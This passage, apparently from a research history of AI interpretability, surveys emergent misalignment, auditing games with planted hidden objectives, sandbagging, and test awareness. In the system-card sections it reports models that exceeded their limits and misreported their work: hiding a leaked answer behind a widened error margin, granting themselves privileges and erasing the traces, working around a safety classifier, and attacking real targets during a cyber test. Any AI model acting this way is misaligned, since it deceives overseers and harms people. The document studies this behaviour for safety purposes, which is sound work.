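Nobody has to know what an activation means to train the pair. The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

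share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Several people had the idea separately. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in its Fellows Program. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had written a similar proposal in 2023.

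Anthropic tried the method on the carrot poem with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, which agreed with the attribution graph for Haiku. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

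A second experiment is better evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common. In the poem, the steering vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but here neither "reward" nor "penalty" appears in the answer. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the original behaviour doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service, so outsiders may not be able to repeat the experiment even on the same model.

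### Invented content

A verbalizer can produce false details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of the poem prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. People can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but they have no such check for claims that the model suspects a trick or is hiding a motive, which matter most for safety.

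Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training while the reconstructions improved.

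The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code that only looked like English. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A harder test came from outside Anthropic. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would need to know to continue a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines what happens when those guesses are bad. The researchers used Anthropic's released code and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B to train one autoencoder on normal guesses and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

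| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Share explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true. Training also reduced the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

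One likely reason is that a description needs only a few correct words. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything else. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal guess, which was about the last word, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode.

In a more encouraging result, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and training removed it completely within 100 steps. Claude's habits therefore don't simply carry over into the final descriptions if they are useless for reconstruction.

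The test used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version of the experiment. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was also far more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. It explained less of the variation than the Qwen autoencoder, at 0.61, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that changing the training reward reduces invented content.

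The autoencoders have one advantage over oracles here because they produce descriptions without being asked a question, so a description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, and an oracle can generate a plausible story around it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording the questions shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

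One disadvantage of the method is that it requires a lot of compute. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took 16 H100s a day and a half, or about 580 chip-hours, and the method generates hundreds of words for each activation. Anthropic released trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, so outsiders can study the method without training their own. Anthropic also uses the method to generate hypotheses when it tests new Claude models before release, and tries to confirm those hypotheses by other means.

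### The Jacobian lens

Another Anthropic method from 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, goes back to describing activations with single words rather than sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a refinement of the logit lens. Given one activation, it produces a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

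A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The researchers compute it between one layer and the last, for many positions in 1,000 texts, and average the results into a single matrix *J*. Then

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Without *J*, this is the logit lens. The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 4 in one text and by 2 in another. The average is 3, so the lens links that direction to "Spanish". If a push in a different direction raises the score by 5 in one text and lowers it by 5 in another, the average is 0 and the lens doesn't link that direction to the word.

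The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Along with words about introspection, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the kind of representation that the lens picks out, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a case where this disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason about that, but left its automatic handling of the language intact.

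The J-lens only multiplies by a fixed matrix and ranks words, so its output can't include a made-up quotation or motive. But people must still interpret what a word like "halfway" means in context, and they can read too much into a suggestive list. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. The basic version also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

Anthropic compared these representations to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic took no position in the paper on whether models have experiences. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes responses from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Anthropic also requested *A review of Anthropic's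 global workspace paper*, which appeared on LessWrong. These reviews gave a self-published paper some of the scrutiny of peer review, although Anthropic chose the reviewers and they were not anonymous.

Other outsiders tried the lens. Hugging Face reproduced a small example on an open-weight model, but the attempt on GPT-2 failed. That failure is a reason not to assume that the lens works on every transformer, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because GPT-2 is much older and less capable than Sonnet 4.5.

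Another post on LessWrong proposed the R-lens to improve the readings in early layers. The R-lens computes the matrix using layerwise relevance propagation, which divides responsibility for an output among the components that produced it. Researchers in Berlin had developed this technique by 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier relied on, so it came from the saliency-map tradition that Olah had wanted to leave behind.

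The J++ lens, from Kola Ayonrinde's fellowship project, adopts the R-lens's change and adds two more. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which the J-lens weights equally with the rest. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, mostly to discard the clusters that produce poor readings. It also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes.

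On the project's own tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The code and finished lenses are public, and the demonstration model is Qwen3.6-27B, so outsiders can repeat the comparison on a model much larger than GPT-2.

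## 2025: three kinds of group study emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers at several non-profits and universities reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it hostile on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. By the end of July, other researchers had reproduced it in small open-weight models, OpenAI had looked for its cause inside GPT-4o, and a team from Anthropic's Fellows Program had developed a way to screen training data for unwanted character traits.

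### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests adapted from the "sleeper agents" experiment, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, praised Nazi ideology and wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

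The team measured the effect by repeatedly asking eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence, so that garbled text would not count as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 20% of the time. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50% after fine-tuning. However, the team had selected the eight questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

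Three comparison models did not become similarly misaligned:

- One learned to write secure code.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.

The second comparison suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. The third is relevant to an objection in the Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, which argues that the training had damaged the model's inhibitions. But the insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, which would be odd if it had merely lost its inhibitions.

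None of the nine researchers listed a frontier company as an employer. Eight came from the non-profits Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, five universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the ninth, Nathan Labenz, had no affiliation. They could study GPT-4o because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, and OpenAI also gave them computing credits. But customers of that service get only text back, so the team could not look for the cause in GPT-4o's activations.

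### Small models and a single direction

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and three colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind, made the effect much easier to study. They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Even models with 0.5 billion parameters showed some misalignment. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, according to the summary of their work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI.

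Turner and colleagues also found that a tiny change to the model was enough. They left the original weights alone and trained only two vectors, *a* and *b*, attached to one matrix *W* in one layer:

output = *Wx* + (*a*ᵀ*x*) *b*

The product *a*ᵀ*x* is a single number, so for any input the addition can only push the activations along *b*, more or less strongly. ROME's edits to facts have the same form. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the two vectors together contain about 19,000 numbers.

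In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better.

This does not explain why a model learns general hostility when the training requires only bad medical advice. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) summarizes later work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a narrow solution exists, but that the model learned it only when they added a penalty for drifting from its original predictions. They found that the broad solution was more stable and more efficient.

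### OpenAI looks inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues could record GPT-4o's activations, which nobody outside OpenAI could do. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features and used it to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or advice:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and averaged each feature's strength.
2. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They steered with each one, and kept the ten that most increased misalignment in the original model. Subtracting these features reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.
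4. They read the texts that activated those ten.

The most powerful feature, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Several other features concerned sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. On this account, playing a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model also shows the character's other behaviour.

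Some of the evidence for this account did not require interpretability. When the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became just as misaligned. Betley and colleagues, who had no such model, ruled out safety training as the sole cause by fine-tuning a Qwen model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

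The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the team had ranked the features using some of those same misaligned models, which weakens this evidence. A better test mixed bad training examples with good ones. The behavioural evaluation first detected misalignment when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already substantially more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the main evaluation, though other behavioural tests found that it had become more deceptive.

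The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with just over 100 examples, reduced the rate to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Three months after DeepMind's team had made SAE research a lower priority, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they had made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. This was their judgement of their own work, not a measured comparison, and Soligo and colleagues had found an effective direction by subtracting average activations. The SAE's advantage was that it came with examples of what each direction responds to. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was an easy case because they knew what behaviour to look for, a model could grade it, and they had versions of the model they studied from before and after a brief fine-tuning.

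In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing removed the need for a second model in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, with the slope-based approximation that researchers use to find circuits. This identified more features that could change the behaviour than the before-and-after comparison had. The same feature, which responded to heated political argument, ranked first for both emergent misalignment and a separate fault in which a model inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds that training on bad advice also weakens features that support good behaviour.

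### Persona vectors

The persona vectors project, led by Runjin Chen, brought together people from Anthropic, two universities and the safety organisations Constellation and Truthful AI, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*. One of them, Owain Evans, had supervised the original discovery of emergent misalignment. The procedure, as VentureBeat describes it, starts from a plain description of a trait such as "evil". An automated pipeline writes contrasting instructions ("You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI") and a set of questions, then collects the model's answers. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers with the trait and on answers without it. The same calculation had done well at detecting concepts in AxBench. The advance was to automate the rest of the procedure, so that researchers could get a vector for almost any trait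 without labelling data.

To screen a training set, Chen and colleagues compared each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of (*h* on the training answer − *h* on the model's own answer) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

If a training answer measures 6 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 2, that example pushes the model by 4. In tests on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the average push predicted well how the model's character would change. The Decoder reports that the method also flagged examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, that were not obviously bad to people. It caught some examples that a language model acting as judge had missed.

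Researchers can also use the vectors to correct a model. Subtracting the "evil" vector after training reduces the trait but can harm other abilities. Researchers can instead add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the data put less pressure on the weights to produce it.

### The persona explanation on open models

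Researchers at the University of Bonn repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open-weight models, using SAEs that others had released, including both Gemma Scope collections. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they chose by description could induce misalignment, while features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. The descriptions were useful here, although AxBench had shown how poor such descriptions can be.

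The Bonn team also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. OpenAI's team had also seen little misalignment from human-written data unless the model became incoherent as well. Ordinary human text may therefore be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than the early experiments suggested.

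Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested whether the persona exists before any bad training. He had an untouched 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf's fine-tunes also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code, as the educational versions gave misaligned answers slightly more often.

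Open models also let outside researchers study earlier stages of training, which they cannot do with GPT-4o or Claude. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of an OLMo model's pretraining.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

The finding that misalignment is easy to reverse has held up less well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment, and further training on bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They also found that an abrupt turn in the trained vectors, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently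 track behaviour. They studied only one model, and their result doesn't show that OpenAI's data had the same flaw.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including Evans, found a more serious problem in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

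The same happened with GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. They gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on data with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the harmful training did not fully remove the effect either. OpenAI's evaluation may therefore have missed some misalignment that remained after its reversal.

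Even without hidden triggers, a single misalignment rate doesn't show how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ considerably in what they do wrong.

### Effects on training practice

Interpretability offered developers a way to find bad data, but deleting what they find may not help much. Epifano trained a Qwen model on equal parts bad medical advice and harmless chat. He then either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with correct ones:

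| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

He chose the answers at random from those known to be bad because his attempt to find them automatically had failed. In earlier work he cites, removing the examples an attribution method ranked as most responsible for misalignment reduced it about as much as removing those an ordinary safety classifier flagged.

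Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that the behaviour implies less about the model's character. It has the clearest record of use at a frontier company of any countermeasure, and it does not involve the model's internals. It builds on the same observation as the educational-code comparison. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in production training, but they found that it too can leave misalignment that particular prompts trigger. VentureBeat reports only that Anthropic suggested it would use persona vectors on future Claude models. OpenAI's team advised developers to check the accuracy of data used late in training, but the team's behavioural results alone would have justified that advice.

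The strongest evidence that interpretability added something is that the toxic persona feature signalled a problem early, at 5% bad data. Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment at 5% insecure code with behavioural tests alone, by asking for Python strings. They used a different mixture of data, but their result suggests that the feature was responding to a real change that OpenAI's questions had missed. A tester has to know what the bad data looked like to write such a prompt, whereas the feature signalled the problem on ordinary questions. OpenAI demonstrated this early detection on deliberately contaminated sets of 6,000 examples, far smaller and simpler than the data used to train a commercial model.

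## 2025 and 2026: interpretability in safety audits and monitoring

The researchers who studied emergent misalignment knew what was wrong with their models because they had caused it, but safety auditors usually don't know the flaw in advance. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried interpretability methods under this harder condition, first on models with planted flaws and then on commercial ones.

### The hidden-objective game

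In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game. They had trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting errors in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

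The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth had neither. The successful teams used a mixture of SAEs, searches through the training data and ordinary prompting, so their success doesn't show that the SAEs were necessary. It is better evidence that access to the weights and training data helps. An outside group that can only send messages to a commercial model is in much the same position as the team that failed.

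People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time, but they still had only one model to investigate.

### 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues, who came from Anthropic, its Fellows Program, MATS and the University of Freiburg, built a larger set. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and chose 14 behaviours to hide in it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour they made four models, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it:

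- To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.
- To hide it, they trained the model either on answers that gave nothing away, or on such answers together with confessions that it should avoid.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

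| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion | about 35% |
| Plain text completion, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing behavioural auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural and used a helper model. The tools that used model internals did less well, and how much they helped depended heavily on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had the same training against confession but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the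 success rate by three or four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

The comparison wasn't quite even. The helper model accounts for nearly all of the gain from text completion, and no internal tool had similar help. The SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles produced readings from the same 50 generic prompts, regardless of what the agent was investigating. The result is therefore better evidence of how well these particular tools work when an agent uses them than of how much information the activations contain.

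In some cases the agent had the right information but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the known tests. Its SAE features referred to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

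SAEs helped the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation, raising its successes from 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone to 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two behavioural tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, while with one behavioural tool the agent succeeded in at least 14 of 16 investigations.

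On this evidence, internal methods do not beat the baseline. The planted behaviours may even have been easier for these methods to detect, since Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activations. Faults that develop during ordinary training could be more diffuse. The researchers released all the models, so others with enough hardware can try to improve on these results.

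Some faults are harder to find by observing a model's behaviour. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, behavioural access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game. This fits Marks's argument that examining a model's internals should help most when its outputs don't reveal enough, although the failure of behavioural methods doesn't show that internal ones would succeed.

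### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an examination of the model's internals before its release in 2025, which Anthropic believed was the first of its kind for a frontier model. In behavioural tests, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on 100 "honeypot" prompts, which are invented situations that tempt a model to do something like delete evidence of its own misconduct. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, which cast some doubt on the result.

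Researchers could discard the answers that mention a test and score the rest. That works only if the model always mentions its suspicion, so Anthropic looked for signs of it in the activations:

1. The team trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On the honeypot prompts, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among those that had strengthened most. The team measured them before the model began to answer, so they couldn't simply reflect its remarks about tests.
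2. They exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and older versions, using a method from Goodfire. If *s* stands for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, the method uses *s*(new) + *α*(*s*(new) − *s*(old)). Suppose "test" scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one. With *α* = 1, the exaggerated score is 5. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answer.
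3. They chose 14 directions that might represent the suspicion and suppressed each one as the model worked. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from subtracting activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".
4. As a control, they suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions above zero. Suppressing random features never produced a misaligned action, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

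Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate was 8–9% with the most effective directions and between 1% and 5%, or zero, with most of the others. People often summarise the outcome as a real misalignment rate of about 8%, but that is close to the maximum, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate an effect. With only 100 prompts, the gap between 8% and Sonnet 4's 11% could also easily be chance.

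The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

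Other explanations could account for some of the increase. In one example, the suppressed model deleted incriminating files without its usual deliberation, and Anthropic acknowledged that the intervention might have impaired its reasoning. A direction could also encode some information about ethics along with the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In an earlier version of the model, without any intervention, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

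Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested explained part of its improvement over earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that the results don't suggest the model was secretly misaligned, since it behaved at least as well as its predecessors even when its suspicion of being tested was suppressed.

Of the audits so far, this one gives the best evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal something behavioural testing misses. The zero result was partly due to the model recognising the test, and its answers alone couldn't have shown how much that recognition mattered. The SAE's main contribution was to show which features had changed. Simple subtraction also worked for the suppression itself, and it produced the example with the deleted files. Anthropic released the model and concluded that safety tests should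 be more realistic and that audits of internals should become standard.

### Accidents and cover-ups

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, from April 2026, applies similar methods to the model's behavior in real work. In a few sessions with Anthropic's staff, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the fact. Anthropic did not see this in the final version.

In one session, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

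The researchers read the activations with SAEs and with a verbalizer, which describes activations in words. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model chose its margin of error. The finding about the search is more useful, because a transcript can't establish that an action was innocent. The later activations add little, because the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

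In another session, the model gave itself privileges it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and left a comment with a plausible reason for the cleanup. Features for concealment were active at that point, and the verbalizer's output described a cleanup to avoid detection. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was aware of deceiving people, even though its text was ambiguous. Verbalizers sometimes invent details, so it matters that the features supported the same interpretation, although both methods read the same activations.

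The two methods don't always give the same result. When a safety classifier blocked an action and the model tried to get around the block, features for secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who saw only the active features could have reached a harsher conclusion.

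Steering experiments gave another reason for caution by showing that a feature's activity alone doesn't establish whether it pushes the model towards an action or away from it. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for passwords and other credentials, because it treated the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the same feature also reduced this behaviour, but in that case because the model didn't consider it.

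The team also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, in an earlier version of the model where they were more common. Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more frequent, while steering it towards frustration, paranoia or caution made them less frequent. The model reasoned before acting more often when steered towards caution or negative emotions, and this reasoning usually led it to identify the risk. The same pattern appeared in transcripts without steering.

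These analyses explained episodes that people had already found in transcripts, and a simpler method sometimes explained them better. Anthropic struggled to attribute changes in the model's behaviour during training to particular features, but in some cases, searching the training data for key phrases found examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

### Measuring awareness of tests

Anthropic has continued to check whether its models suspect they are being tested without saying so. For Mythos Preview, it first removed the simulated conversations that openly mentioned testing. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on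 its behaviour so far.

In Anthropic's November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices. The judge gave 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and any sign of awareness.

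The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that criticises Anthropic for leaving out the most important number. Anthropic published how often evaluation awareness seemed to influence a choice, but gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had tried to estimate this.

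Outsiders have measured an effect of this kind without access to internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, a sibling of Mythos 5.2, on a task that invites cheating. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from waiting for it to suspect so. But anyone who can pay for access can repeat the test.

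### An incident, and what outsiders can check

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at UK AISI acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and attributed 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. Anthropic and UK AISI published their separate investigations on the same day in October.

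For that investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation and studied what the model did and wrote (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

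Comparing a model's actions with its answers in this way doesn't require its weights, but it leaves open whether Mythos 5 in some sense took its targets to be simulated or only wrote that they were. Activations might help answer that question, but Anthropic controls access to them.

Companies also decide who may investigate and what they may see. For an earlier set of incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement giving the evaluator METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff, who were allowed to share confidential information. But in September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

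Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 or check which features were active when Mythos Preview hid the leak. Readers see only the examples and measures the company chose to publish. Anthropic has published unflattering results, which is some reason to trust its accounts, but it is still reporting on its own products.

Monitoring AI agents without studying their internals may also be getting less reliable. Developers typically have another model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), examined how audits, monitoring and incident investigations could all become harder. Its co-author Joseph Bloom helped launch Neuronpedia before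 joining the institute.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

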